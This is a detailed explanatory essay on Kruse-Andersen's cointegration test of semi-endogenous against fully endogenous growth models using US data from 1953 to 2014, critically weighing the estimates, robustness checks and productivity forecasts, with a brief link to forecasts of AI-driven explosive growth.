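# Kruse-Andersen's Test of Semi-Endogenous Against Fully Endogenous Growth, and Its Use in Forecasts of AI-Driven Growth

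## Two theories of productivity growth and how data could separate them

In 2017, the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen, then finishing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, used American data to test two theories of how research raises productivity. Under fully endogenous growth, a country that spends a constant share of its income on research can keep productivity growing at a constant rate forever. Under semi-endogenous growth, each advance takes more research than the one before, so growth lasts only while the research effort keeps growing, which eventually requires a growing labour force.

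Kruse-Andersen's test has three versions. The discussion paper *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (April 2017) used data for 1953 to 2014 and reported evidence against fully endogenous growth and in favour of semi-endogenous growth. The thesis *R&D-Based Economic Growth, Directed Technical Change, and Environmental Policy*, submitted in August 2017, reached the same conclusion from data for the same years. The journal article *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (2023) extended the data to 2018. It again reported evidence against fully endogenous growth, but found support for several alternatives, including semi-endogenous growth.

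Forecasters of AI's economic effects care which theory is right because, under semi-endogenous growth, the supply of people limits how fast research can expand. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas (Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Tom Davidson's report on whether AI could bring explosive growth, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, relies on semi-endogenous models.

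### Ideas, machines and the parameter φ

Productivity here means multifactor productivity (MFP), which is output not accounted for by measured quantities of labour and capital. If a bakery bakes 2% more bread than last year with the same ovens and hours of work, its MFP has risen by 2%. Research intensity is spending on research and development as a share of GDP.

Research contributes to growth differently from machinery because any number of people can use one idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program whose code was written once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a little salt and sugar in the right amount of water. The same recipe can save any number of children. Economists call ideas like these nonrival goods.

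Production therefore has increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input, including design work, more than doubles output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive and then builds a factory. A second, identical factory doubles output without further design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours and obtained a drive with 50% more capacity, two factories would have produced three times the original amount of storage. It also follows that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per person.

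How fast does the stock of ideas grow? Write A for the stock, R for the number of researchers and δ for a constant that measures how productive they are. In its simplest form the models' equation is

growth rate of A = δ × R × A^(φ − 1)

The spillover parameter φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders new discovery. If φ equals one, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a given number of researchers adds the same percentage to knowledge every year, however much is already known. If φ is between zero and one, old discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep that percentage constant. If φ is below zero, old discoveries make new ones harder to find, because researchers have already found the easier things (the "fishing-out" effect). Suppose the stock of ideas quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. Growth is unchanged if φ is one,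 but it falls to half its previous rate if φ is one half, to a quarter if φ is zero, and to a sixteenth if φ is minus one.

Most of this literature measures R by researchers' labour alone, while Kruse-Andersen and some others use research spending (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023). Spending needs an adjustment because a dollar of research achieves less as technology becomes more advanced. The thesis model makes this adjustment, and φ = 1 still has the meaning given above.

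### From Romer to the second generation

Romer's model set φ to one, which means that an engineer's output of new designs rises in exact proportion to the stock of existing designs. Romer reasoned that an engineer working today produces more than one with the same years of schooling a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on all the designs added since. That is plausible, but exact proportionality is a much stronger claim, and Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer treated whether research opportunities would dwindle as an empirical question and saw no recent evidence of decline.

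Romer held the population and its stock of skills fixed, which hid another feature of the model. If the population grows and a constant fraction of it works in research, R grows too, and with φ equal to one, the growth rate rises in proportion. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate, and a steadily expanding population makes growth accelerate without limit. The models of Grossman and Helpman and of Aghion and Howitt, which with Romer's make up the first generation of fully endogenous growth theory, share this property.

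Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested the first-generation theory against US data. The number of American scientists and engineers engaged in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. According to the theory, this five-fold rise should have increased growth from 2% a year to something like 10%. But when Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per head for 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987, the line overestimated actual income by only about 5%. The change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is estimated imprecisely, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, but the predicted rise of about 8 points is still far outside that range.

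Jones noted that the number of researchers had also climbed steeply in France, Germany and Japan (in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987). Because ideas cross borders, a single country may be the wrong unit of analysis, but he argued that pooling these three countries with the United States would not remove the problem.

Jones's own remedy was to let φ fall below one. A can then grow at a constant rate only if R grows fast enough to offset the drag from A, and that constant rate equals the growth rate of R divided by (1 − φ). The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for ever, so long-run growth is n/(1 − φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year when φ is one half, 1% when φ is zero, and a third of 1% when φ is minus two, which is roughly the value Jones inferred in 2021 from aggregate American data. If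 n is zero, the growth rate falls towards zero, although productivity keeps rising.

In this theory, a government that permanently raises research intensity gets a permanently higher level of income but only a temporary rise in growth, though that rise can last a long time. Jones calculated in 2021 that if an economy is growing at 2% and its long-run rate is 1%, its growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if φ is minus two, and about 200 years if φ is 0.8. Because the transition can be this slow, the theory does not require past growth to have followed population. Jones attributes only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth in income per person since 1950 to population growth, and most of the remainder to more schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of talent.

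Many growth economists disliked the conclusion that policy cannot alter long-run growth, and in the late 1990s several of them found another way to answer Jones. Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* starts from Jones's objection. In this second generation of fully endogenous models, a larger population also supports more products, and research on one product does little for the others. An economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products has ten researchers per product. If its population doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, which is still ten researchers per product. Growth then depends on the fraction of resources that goes into research, not on the size of the population.

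Jones (1998), in *Growth*, wrote the number of products as L^β, where L is population. Productivity growth within each product line is then δ × s × L^(1 − β), where s is the fraction of people in research. Population drops out of the formula only if β is exactly one. If β is below one, growth accelerates as population grows, as in the first-generation models. If β is above one, research per product falls as population grows, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. The second-generation models also need φ to be exactly one within each product line, so they require two exact equalities where the first generation required one. This is a reason to doubt them, though it hardly refutes them. Jones thought that only estimates of the parameters could settle which class of models was right.

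The thesis also considers a case in which the number of products grows in proportion to population, as in second-generation theories, but φ is below one and variety in itself adds nothing to productivity. Growth is then less than exponential. Productivity rises forever, but at a rate that falls towards zero regardless of how employment changes. The theories' predictions differ most clearly when research intensity is constant and population growth slows.

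| Theory | Main assumptions | Productivity growth if research intensity is constant and population growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation fully endogenous | φ = 1; total research counts | Goes on rising, less quickly, until the population stops growing |
| Second-generation fully endogenous | φ = 1; research per product counts | Stays constant |
| Semi-endogenous | φ below one; a larger population still helps | Falls, in the long run in proportion to population growth |
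| Less-than-exponential | φ below one; a larger population does not help | Falls towards zero, with or without the slowdown in population |

The second-generation entry needs a small qualification because consumers in Jones's 1998 version also gain from variety itself. Slower population growth therefore lowers the growth of income per head in that version, but cannot stop it.

### The American record, 1960 to 2014

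A pattern in US data prompted the test. According to Kruse-Andersen's thesis, US research spending stayed between 2% and 3% of GDP from 1960 to 2014, while MFP growth, smoothed to remove short-term swings, fell from over 2% a year to less than 0.5%. Employment more than doubled over the same period.

First-generation models cannot explain the decline in productivity growth, because they predict that growth should have risen. Second-generation models do better but still fit poorly, because research intensity was roughly flat and so growth should have been too. Semi-endogenous growth theory can accommodate the decline, but only indirectly. Employment grew at a fairly steady rate for most of the period, so the theory's long-run growth rate would have been fairly steady as well. However, research intensity jumped in the 1950s and stayed at the higher level after 1957. Such a jump should raise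 growth temporarily, and the fading of that effect could explain the decline. Less-than-exponential growth would also fit the two end points.

Comparing growth at two end points gives weak evidence, because the result depends on the years chosen. Productivity growth was fast in the 1950s and 1960s, slow in the 1970s and 1980s, faster from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and then slow again, starting before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A comparison of 1980 with 2000 would therefore show an acceleration. Kruse-Andersen, like Ha and Howitt in an earlier test, instead looked for a relation that holds across all the years, which requires careful statistics.

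### Unit roots and cointegration

A series has a unit root if shocks to it never die away. Suppose the coffee beans for one cup cost 50 cents, and each year the cost rises by 5 cents if a coin lands heads and falls by 5 cents if it lands tails. The cost has no tendency to return to 50 cents. After a run of heads it may reach 80 cents, and from there it is as likely to rise as to fall. The name "unit root" comes from the equation "this year's value equals ρ times last year's value, plus a shock", with ρ equal to one. If ρ were one half, an 8-cent shock would shrink to 4 cents after a year, then 2, then 1, and the series would keep returning to its usual level.

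Now suppose the café aims to charge the cost of the beans plus two dollars, but is sometimes slow to change its menu. The price of a cup wanders as the cost does, but the gap between them keeps returning to two dollars. The two series are cointegrated, meaning that each wanders but some combination of them, here the gap, keeps returning to a fixed level.

A chess club in another town also gains or loses five members a year on the toss of a coin. Its membership has no link to the price of coffee, but both may easily drift upwards over twenty years, and an ordinary regression may well then show a strong and "significant" relationship. Over the next twenty years the two could drift apart. The usual formulas go wrong because they treat each year as fresh evidence, when in a wandering series this year's value is mostly last year's, so twenty observations of two such series provide little more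 evidence than one. To test for cointegration, we check whether the gap between the two series keeps closing.

Employment and productivity in the United States have both trended upwards for decades, so the danger applies here. The growth theories specify which combination of variables should remain stable. In the equation for A, if the growth rate of knowledge keeps returning to a stable level, then so must R × A^(φ − 1), or in logarithms, log R − (1 − φ) log A. If φ is below one, research effort and the level of knowledge can each drift, but they must drift together. If φ equals one, the term in A vanishes, and research effort must itself return to a stable level. In the second-generation models, the relevant effort is research intensity, so if productivity growth has no unit root, research intensity should have none either.

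Kruse-Andersen notes that the two theories may produce indistinguishable patterns over short periods, which is the argument for using a long American series. Even so, 1960 to 2014 gives only 55 yearly observations. If ρ were 0.95, about half of any shock would remain after 13 years, and with so few observations it would be hard to distinguish the series from one with a unit root. Shares of GDP pose another problem, because a series with a unit root eventually crosses any limit, while a share must stay between zero and one. Jones faced the same problem with investment rates in 1995 and took the sensible view that a share may still behave like a series with a unit root within its observed range.

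## How the test works and what it found

### The result that Kruse-Andersen challenged

Kruse-Andersen started from an earlier test with the opposite result. Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, argued that US data since the early 1950s fit second-generation fully endogenous growth models, which Howitt had helped develop, better than semi-endogenous ones. The growth rate of research input had fallen by a factor of three, yet productivity growth showed no trend. If productivity growth requires ever-growing research input, as semi-endogenous theory holds, the slower growth of that input should eventually have slowed productivity growth too.

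In a January 2006 draft with the same title, Ha and Howitt (2006) looked for the long-run relation that each theory implies. For semi-endogenous growth, they tested whether productivity and research input were cointegrated. They measured research input by the number of American researchers, the number of researchers in five large industrial economies, and American research spending adjusted for productivity. They could not reject the hypothesis that no such relation exists for any of the three measures. For second-generation theory, they tested whether research intensity keeps returning to a stable level. It seemed to in data for 1953 to 2000, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a series with a unit root would give a result this extreme only about six times in a thousand.

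Ha and Howitt also fitted both theories to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and predicted productivity from then to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's errors were on average almost twice as large as the fully endogenous model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up. This evidence is weaker now, since productivity growth slowed again a few years after their data ended. Ha and Howitt themselves wrote that none of their tests was decisive.

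Kruse-Andersen kept the general method but changed two things. First, in Ha and Howitt's framework, a new product variety only spreads research more thinly, whereas in his it may also make the economy more productive. Second, he treated the jump in American research intensity in the 1950s as a one-off event.

### From output to a testable relation

The model begins with output. Firms combine labour with specialised capital goods, such as lathes, lorries and servers. Write L for employment, K for capital, Q for the number of varieties of capital goods and A for their average level of technology. Output is then

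Y = A^(1 − α) × Q^η × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income, about 0.34 in the United States. The parameter η measures how much variety in itself adds to output. If η is zero, variety adds nothing. If η is 0.1, doubling the number of varieties raises output by about 7% with the same technology, capital and labour.

The number of varieties, Q, depends on employment, L, according to Q = L^β, where β is between zero and one. Doubling employment doubles the number of varieties if β is one and raises it by about 41% if β is one half.

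Technology improves through research. With R now standing for research spending, not the number of researchers,

change in A = λ × A^φ × (R / (A × Q))^σ

Here λ is a constant, φ is the spillover parameter, and σ, which lies between zero and one, measures how strongly extra research raises the flow of new knowledge. Spending is divided by Q because firms spread it over all varieties, and by A because more advanced products cost more to improve.

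Research spending equals research intensity, X, times output, so we can replace R with X × Y. Kruse-Andersen also assumes that the ratio of capital to output is constant, as it roughly was in the United States from the 1950s. Most terms then cancel, which leaves

growth rate of A = constant × A^(φ − 1) × (X × L^(1 − β + βη/(1 − α)))^σ

The exponent on L combines three effects of a larger workforce. More workers produce more output, so the same research intensity pays for more research (the 1). A larger workforce also brings more varieties, over which firms must spread that research (the −β). If variety raises productivity, the extra varieties also increase output and therefore research spending (the last term). The effects sum to zero only if β is one and η is zero, as second-generation theory assumes.

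Nobody can observe A directly. Statisticians measure MFP, which in this model equals A^(1 − α) × Q^η and so mixes the level of technology with the gains from variety. Rewriting the growth equation in terms of MFP and taking logarithms gives a sum of three observable series:

φ̃ × log MFP + log X + β̃ × log L

If the growth rate of technology has no unit root, this sum cannot have one either, so the three series should be cointegrated. The model's parameters determine both coefficients. The productivity coefficient is

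φ̃ = −(1 − φ) / ((1 − α) × σ)

and the employment coefficient is

β̃ = (1 − β) + (βη/(1 − α)) × (1 + (1 − φ)/σ)

The productivity coefficient is therefore zero if φ is one, and negative if φ is below one. The employment coefficient is zero if β is one and η is zero, and positive otherwise. So the signs of the two coefficients are enough to distinguish the theories.

| Theory | Assumptions | Productivity coefficient φ̃ | Employment coefficient β̃ |
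|---|---|---|---|
| Second-generation fully endogenous | φ = 1, β = 1, η = 0 | Zero | Zero |
| Semi-endogenous | φ below one, and either β below one or η above zero | Negative | Positive |
| Less-than-exponential | φ below one, β = 1, η = 0 | Negative | Zero |

First-generation theory requires a productivity coefficient of zero and an employment coefficient of one, but American data had already ruled it out. Kruse-Andersen also allows the sum to follow a time trend, in case research was becoming steadily more or less effective for reasons outside the model, such as growing spillovers from other countries. All the theories in the table imply that this trend is zero.

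### The data and the jump of the 1950s

Kruse-Andersen measured research intensity by dividing total American spending on research and development, as reported by the National Science Foundation, by GDP. He counted employment in full-time equivalents. He used three measures of productivity: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' MFP series for private business, the economist John Fernald's TFP series for the business sector, and GDP per worker. GDP per worker also reflects how much capital each worker has, but it moves in step with MFP if the ratio of capital to output is constant.

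Economists can test one prediction of second-generation theory, that research intensity has no unit root, without estimating any coefficients. Like Ha and Howitt, Kruse-Andersen used the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which estimates how strongly a series moves back towards its usual level or trend. A large negative t-statistic is evidence that it does move back. In his version, a value below about −3.4 is enough to reject a unit root at the 5% level.

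| Series, in logarithms | t-statistic, 1953–2014 | t-statistic, 1960–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research intensity | −3.95 | −2.26 |
| MFP | −1.93 | −3.34 |
| TFP | −2.03 | −3.21 |
| GDP per worker | −2.78 | −2.95 |
| Employment | −1.10 | −1.38 |

Over the full period, research intensity appears to have no unit root, which agrees with Ha and Howitt. Without the first seven years, the evidence for this disappears.

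A few years can strongly affect the result. If a series stays near 1 for three years, jumps to 2, and then wanders for half a century, its first values are far below the average for the whole period, so the jump looks like a strong return to that average. The calculation then gives a strongly negative t-statistic, even though the series has no tendency to return to any level. American research intensity rose fastest between 1955 and 1956, when business and the federal government both greatly increased their spending.

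Kruse-Andersen repeated the test with starting years from 1953 to 1974. For almost every start after 1956, he could not reject a unit root. The same happened when he ended the data in 2000, as Ha and Howitt had, so the disagreement comes from a few early years, not the fourteen years of newer data. He attributes the jump to a transition after the Second World War, which is a reasonable ground for excluding those years.

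The unit-root results are still not the clear evidence against fully endogenous growth that Kruse-Andersen calls them, because failing to reject a unit root does not show that there is one, especially with only 55 observations. A unit root was nearly rejected over the same years even for MFP, which everyone in this debate treats as having one. The results do remove one of the main supports of Ha and Howitt's case.

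There are other reasons to doubt that support. In a critical review of the literature, *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer (2020) argues that some studies included too few lags in their unit-root tests. Lags allow for short-run momentum in a series, and with too few the test rejects a unit root too often. For example, the share of American workers who are researchers roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, yet Herzer found that the test rejects a unit root in this series with one lag, the number the usual criteria select, but not with four. Ha and Howitt also had to estimate the number of researchers in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom before 1965, and errors in such estimates can hide a real relation between research and productivity.

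However, allowing for breaks does not always change the result. *An empirical note on structural breaks in the U.S. R & D* (2013) allows the equation linking research to new knowledge to shift over time, and still favours second-generation theory. This kind of break differs from a jump in research intensity itself.

Even a firm finding that research intensity is stable would not have refuted semi-endogenous growth. As Herzer points out, research intensity is also constant in that theory's long-run equilibrium, because research spending and output grow at the same rate. The theories disagree about whether productivity is tied to the size of the economy, and testing that requires studying productivity, research intensity and employment together.

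### Estimating the three series together

Kruse-Andersen did this with a cointegrated vector autoregression. A vector autoregression is a set of equations, one for each series, in which the recent past of all the series helps to predict each of them. The cointegrated version adds a term for how far the series were from their long-run relation in the previous year. In simplified form, the equation for productivity is

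change in log MFP = a × last year's gap + effects of recent changes in all three series + constant + dummies + shock

The equations for research intensity and employment have the same form and contain the same gap, but each has its own value of *a*. The test estimates φ̃ and β̃, which define the gap, jointly with the other parameters.

The test uses three equations rather than one because every series in an economy may react to the others. When productivity rises, firms may spend more on research or hire more people, and these responses would distort an equation that treated productivity as the only series that adjusts. One equation would be enough for a café owner who adjusts the price of a cup when it gets out of line with the cost of beans, because the cost of beans does not react to the café's prices.

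Kruse-Andersen used 55 annual observations from 1960 to 2014 and three lags, so each equation includes changes over the two previous years. Two lags often did better on one standard criterion, but he preferred three because they made the estimates less sensitive to other choices.

He also included dummy variables to remove the effects of exceptional years. After the oil embargo of 1973, MFP fell by more than 3% in 1974 and then recovered quickly. A temporary dummy treats the fall and recovery as a single passing event. He used similar dummies for 1963, after a historically large increase in federal research spending, and for 1982 and 1993, which he associates with recessions. A permanent dummy for 2009 allows for the lasting drop in employment after the financial crisis. He selected the years other than 2009 by repeatedly finding the model's largest error, adding a dummy for that year and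 re-estimating the model, until no very large errors remained.

With MFP, each equation has 13 coefficients besides those of the long-run relation: six for recent changes, five for dummies, one for the gap and one constant. Fifty-five observations are not many for estimating that number of coefficients.

The method also assumes that a long-run relation exists. Kruse-Andersen checked this with the Johansen test, which is used to determine how many long-run relations connect a set of series. His model implies a single relation, and he could not reject that hypothesis using MFP (p = 0.39), TFP (p = 0.74) or GDP per worker (p = 0.46). But the statistic he reports is designed to detect more than one relation, so a high p-value does not rule out that there is none. He gives no result for the hypothesis of no relation, so the case for a single relation depends partly on the theory.

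### The estimates for 1960 to 2014

The main estimates, from the August 2017 thesis, leave out the time trend. Kruse-Andersen's tests did not reject this restriction for any productivity measure (p = 0.607 with MFP), but leaving out the trend greatly affects the productivity coefficient.

| Productivity measure | Productivity coefficient φ̃ | Employment coefficient β̃ | p-value for less-than-exponential growth |
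|---|---|---|---|
| MFP | −3.46 (t = −3.75) | 1.68 (t = 3.02) | 0.124 |
| TFP | −3.44 (t = −3.73) | 1.64 (t = 2.99) | 0.063 |
| GDP per worker | −2.20 (t = −6.34) | 1.60 (t = 5.29) | 0.006 |

The −2.20 for GDP per worker is φ̃ multiplied by (1 − α), so dividing it by 0.66 gives a φ̃ of −3.33, close to the other two estimates.

The estimates have the signs that semi-endogenous growth theory predicts. If MFP rises by 1%, the MFP estimates imply that either research intensity must rise by about 3.5% (for example, from 2.75% of GDP to about 2.85%) or employment must rise by about 2.1% to keep technology growing at the same rate. In second-generation theory, neither would have to change.

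A productivity coefficient of −3.46 implies that φ is below one, but how far below depends on σ. If σ is 0.042, a value Kruse-Andersen takes from another study, φ is about 0.90, and old discoveries still help researchers a great deal. If σ were 0.5, φ would be about −0.14, and old discoveries would make new ones slightly harder to find. In the 2023 article, Kruse-Andersen describes the results as consistent with fishing-out.

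The employment coefficients are all above one, which is possible in the model only if new varieties raise productivity, since β̃ equals 1 − β when η is zero. Kruse-Andersen takes this as support for his extension of Ha and Howitt's framework. This support is rather weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the MFP estimate runs from about 0.6 to 2.8. Semi-endogenous growth, however, requires only a positive coefficient.

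Less-than-exponential growth is harder to dismiss, because it too has φ below one. To test it, Kruse-Andersen set both the time trend and the employment coefficient to zero and measured how much worse the model then fitted the data. The p-value is the probability of a loss of fit at least this large if the two restrictions are true, not the probability that the theory is true. At the usual 5% level, he could not reject less-than-exponential growth with MFP (p = 0.124), narrowly failed to reject it with TFP (p = 0.063), and clearly rejected it with GDP per worker (p = 0.006).

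Employment has a t-statistic of 3.02, yet a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model's fit with and without a restriction, does not reject dropping employment and the trend together (p = 0.124). One reason is that the test is joint, and dropping the trend barely worsens the fit. Another is that t-statistics are less reliable than likelihood-ratio tests in small samples, which is why Kruse-Andersen gives priority to the likelihood-ratio tests.

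Kruse-Andersen ran the same kind of test on the assumption that φ equals one. Setting the trend and the productivity coefficient to zero gives a p-value of 0.045 with MFP, 0.020 with TFP and 0.002 with GDP per worker. The employment coefficient then turns negative, which contradicts all the theories. The MFP results imply that, once the trend is removed, the p-value is roughly 0.015 for dropping productivity and 0.05 for dropping employment. The evidence that φ is below one is therefore stronger than the evidence that a larger workforce helps productivity to grow.

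## How much weight the result can bear

### Productivity or the calendar

The case against φ = 1 depends heavily on leaving out the time trend, as the estimates above do. With the trend in the long-run relation, the productivity coefficient for MFP shrinks from −3.46 to −0.77 and no longer differs reliably from zero (t = −0.93). The version with a trend is also unstable, and its results change as Kruse-Andersen adds the dummies for exceptional years one at a time.

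| Dummies in the MFP model, 1960–2014 | φ̃ with the trend | φ̃ without the trend | p-value for dropping the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.46 | −3.00 | 0.093 |
| 2009 | 8.04 | −3.49 | 0.289 |
| 1974, 2009 | 13.69 | −3.71 | 0.423 |
| 1974, 1982, 2009 | 56.80 | −3.76 | 0.699 |
| 1974, 1982, 1993, 2009 | −1.47 | −3.66 | 0.770 |
| 1963, 1974, 1982, 1993, 2009 | −0.77 | −3.46 | 0.607 |

A positive coefficient would mean that φ is above one and that growth accelerates by itself, which none of the competing theories predicts. The very large values arise because the method fixes the coefficient on research intensity at one, so a productivity coefficient of 56.8 means that research intensity has almost no weight in the relation. Dividing everything by 56.8 leaves little more than MFP rising along a straight line by about 0.8% a year. In that model the method probably detected steady productivity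 growth rather than a link between productivity and research.

The likelihood-ratio test does not reject dropping the time trend in any of the six models, though only narrowly in the one without dummies. But with 55 observations, failing to reject a zero trend is weak evidence that the trend is zero. In the main model, the test does reject a relation that excludes both the trend and productivity (p = 0.045). Employment grew for half a century while research intensity stayed roughly flat, so a stable relation needs another term that rises steadily, which could be either productivity or the time trend.

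The choice between the trend and productivity is therefore partly theoretical. The estimated trend is negative, which would mean that research becomes less effective every year, as if about 2% of the spending disappeared, regardless of how much researchers had already discovered. One reason for allowing a trend was growing spillovers from foreign research, but those would make it positive. Productivity seems the more natural candidate, because there is at least a reason for accumulated discoveries to make further percentage gains harder.

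Keeping the trend would do little to support fully endogenous growth. The employment coefficient is then 1.49 (t-statistic 3.55), whereas second-generation theory requires it to be zero. If φ were one while research lost effectiveness at this rate, employment would have to grow by about 1.4% a year to offset the loss, so a constant research intensity would still not be enough to sustain steady growth. The trend is therefore a serious problem for the estimate of φ, but less so for the broader finding that steady growth has needed a growing workforce.

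Without the trend, the results of the remaining checks agree fairly well. Kruse-Andersen re-estimated the main model for every 50-year period from 1957–2006 to 1965–2014. He rejected a zero productivity coefficient in all of them and a zero employment coefficient in most, but the periods are hardly independent, since even the first and last share 42 of their 50 years. Counting only research that businesses perform, about 70% of the total, gives coefficients of −4.13 and 1.95. Other measures would have counted more strongly against fully endogenous growth. Business-funded research has grown much faster than GDP since 1953, and the number of researchers has risen substantially relative to population, while productivity growth has slowed.

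The full sample from 1953 gives less support than Kruse-Andersen suggests. With extra dummies for the 1956 jump in research intensity and for 1959, the likelihood-ratio test no longer rejects dropping productivity together with the trend, either with MFP (p = 0.403) or with TFP (p = 0.375), although the pattern of coefficients looks the same: −2.76 (t = −2.52) and 1.28 (t = 1.87). He trusts this test over t-statistics elsewhere, and by that standard the test does not reject φ = 1 over the full period with either measure. It does so only with GDP per worker (p = 0.007). The p-value for GDP per worker is 0.007 or less in every variant in the thesis, which makes it his strongest evidence, provided that the capital-output ratio really was constant.

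### What the estimates determine

The estimate of about 0.90 for φ depends on setting σ, the strength of research's effect on new knowledge, at 0.042. Kruse-Andersen took that value from Venturini, who used patents to measure new knowledge in American manufacturing industries. Other studies do little to support it, since the estimates of σ in Herzer's review range from below 0.04 to above one.

This uncertainty matters for the fishing-out effects in the 2023 article. If fishing-out means a φ below zero, the thesis estimates imply it only when σ is above about 0.44, ten times the borrowed value. Kruse-Andersen's abstract describes fishing-out more loosely, as innovations becoming harder to achieve as technologies advance, which is true in percentage terms whenever φ is below one.

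Long-run growth is easier to determine, because σ drops out. If research intensity is constant, the three-series relation can stay stable only if productivity growth offsets employment growth:

long-run MFP growth = (β̃ / |φ̃|) × employment growth = (1.68 / 3.46) × employment growth

MFP therefore grows 0.49 times as fast as employment, and dividing by 1 − α gives a ratio of 0.74 for GDP per worker. The second ratio is more stable than the two coefficients behind it. It is 0.72 with TFP, 0.73 with GDP per worker, 0.71 with business research, 0.70 in the full sample and 0.67 without any dummies. All six figures come from much the same data and depend on the assumption that employment belongs in the relation, whereas under less-than-exponential growth the ratio is zero.

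### The forecasts

Kruse-Andersen used these estimates to project American productivity to 2060, holding research intensity at its 2014 level of 2.75% of GDP. GDP per worker had grown by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2014.

| Case | Employment growth a year | MFP growth a year | Growth of GDP per worker a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, employment grows as in 1960–2014 | 1.55% | 0.75% in the long run | 1.1% in the long run |
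| Semi-endogenous, official labour-force projections | 0.4% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.3% |
| The same, with σ = 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.3% in 2060 | 0.4% in 2060 |
| Less-than-exponential | 1.55%, without effect | 0.3% in 2060, later zero | 0.5% in 2060, later zero |

The headline figure of 1.1% is an upper bound because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the labour force to grow much more slowly than before. Under the Bureau's projections, the semi-endogenous forecast for 2060 is lower than the less-than-exponential one, although growth eventually falls to zero only in the less-than-exponential forecast. Raising research intensity to 3.25% of GDP would slow the decline in growth but not stop it.

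How quickly growth falls to these rates is much less certain, because of a step in the algebra. The model makes the growth rate of technology a product of powers, so taking logarithms should give

log(growth rate of A) = constant + σ × (φ̃ log MFP + log X + β̃ log L)

The forecasting equation instead has the growth rate itself on the left:

growth rate of A = constant + σ × (φ̃ log MFP + log X + β̃ log L)

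Kruse-Andersen calls this substitution an approximation, and it is mostly harmless for the cointegration test. If growth keeps returning to a stable positive level, so does its logarithm, and the right-hand side must be stable either way. Using growth itself also avoids taking the logarithm of a negative number in years such as 1974, when productivity fell. Herzer makes the same substitution and describes it as the usual practice in studies of this type.

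The difference between the two equations matters a great deal for a forecast, however. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year, φ is 0.90, and employment and research intensity are constant. After a year, technology is 1% more advanced. Under the first equation, growth then falls by about 0.1%, from 1% to 0.999%. Under the second, it falls by about 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 0.9%, which is a hundred times as much. With σ at 0.042, doubling research intensity would raise growth from 1% to about 1.03% under the first equation and to almost 4% under the second.

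In the scenario with 1.55% employment growth, the second equation closes half the distance to long-run growth in about seven years. With the same parameters and the historical average as a starting point, the first equation would take more than a thousand years. Even if σ were close to one, the highest value the model allows, it would take about 50 years. Both equations give the same long-run rate, so the choice between them doesn't affect the figures of 1.1% and 0.3%, but the thesis gives no good reason to expect those rates within a few decades. The same question about timing applies to the forecasts in the 2023 article, in which the slowdown also continues over the coming decades.

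This also affects how to judge the forecasts against later data. If American productivity growth has stayed well above 0.3% since 2014, that counts against the approximation but hardly at all against the long-run relation. The comparison must also allow for any rise in research intensity since then, because the projections hold it constant. Kruse-Andersen thought that another decade of data might challenge some of his conclusions, but the 2023 article added only four years. It claims, more cautiously, that the evidence supports several alternatives and not semi-endogenous growth alone. This fits the thesis estimates better than the original claim did, because less-than-exponential growth had survived the tests with both MFP and TFP.

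### Rival tests

Most earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. Herzer reviews 17 of them, not including Kruse-Andersen's. Nine favour second-generation theory and only one favours standard semi-endogenous growth. Three support a mixed version in which new products absorb part of the extra research, three contradict all of these theories, and one is evidence against semi-endogenous growth but does not establish its rival.

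Madsen's 2008 study is among the broadest of the nine. It covers 21 rich countries from 1965 to 2004, and 14 of them from 1900, and measures research by spending and patents. According to Herzer, Madsen found strong evidence that research input moves with the size of the economy, as second-generation theory predicts, but only weak evidence that productivity moves with research input. In most of Madsen's regressions, productivity growth was higher where research intensity was higher, while the growth of research input either had no significant effect or had the wrong sign.

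Herzer has two objections to this kind of evidence. The first is that patents have been a poor measure of knowledge, at least since 1980. From 1980 to 2014 the stock of American patent applications grew by 2.8% a year. If patents tracked useful knowledge, this should have raised output per worker by 4.3% a year, but output per worker grew by only 1.6%. The second is that regressions in growth rates leave out catching-up. If research determines the level of productivity in the long run, a country whose productivity is below that level will grow faster for a while, and omitting this can hide the effect of research input. Herzer adds, however, that Madsen looked for such a long-run link in levels and found little sign of it.

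A closer comparison is with Saunoris and Payne, who in 2011 tested American data for 1960 to 2007, nearly the same years as Kruse-Andersen. They too looked for a long-run relation between research spending, productivity and the size of the economy. Herzer reports that, in their estimates, research spending rose one for one with the size of the economy and productivity had no significant effect of its own, as second-generation theory predicts. They measured size by GDP or by employment multiplied by productivity, whereas Kruse-Andersen entered employment separately. Kruse-Andersen also added dummies for exceptional years and used a sample with seven more years of slow growth. It is unclear which difference matters most, but a conclusion that changes this easily within one country's data deserves caution.

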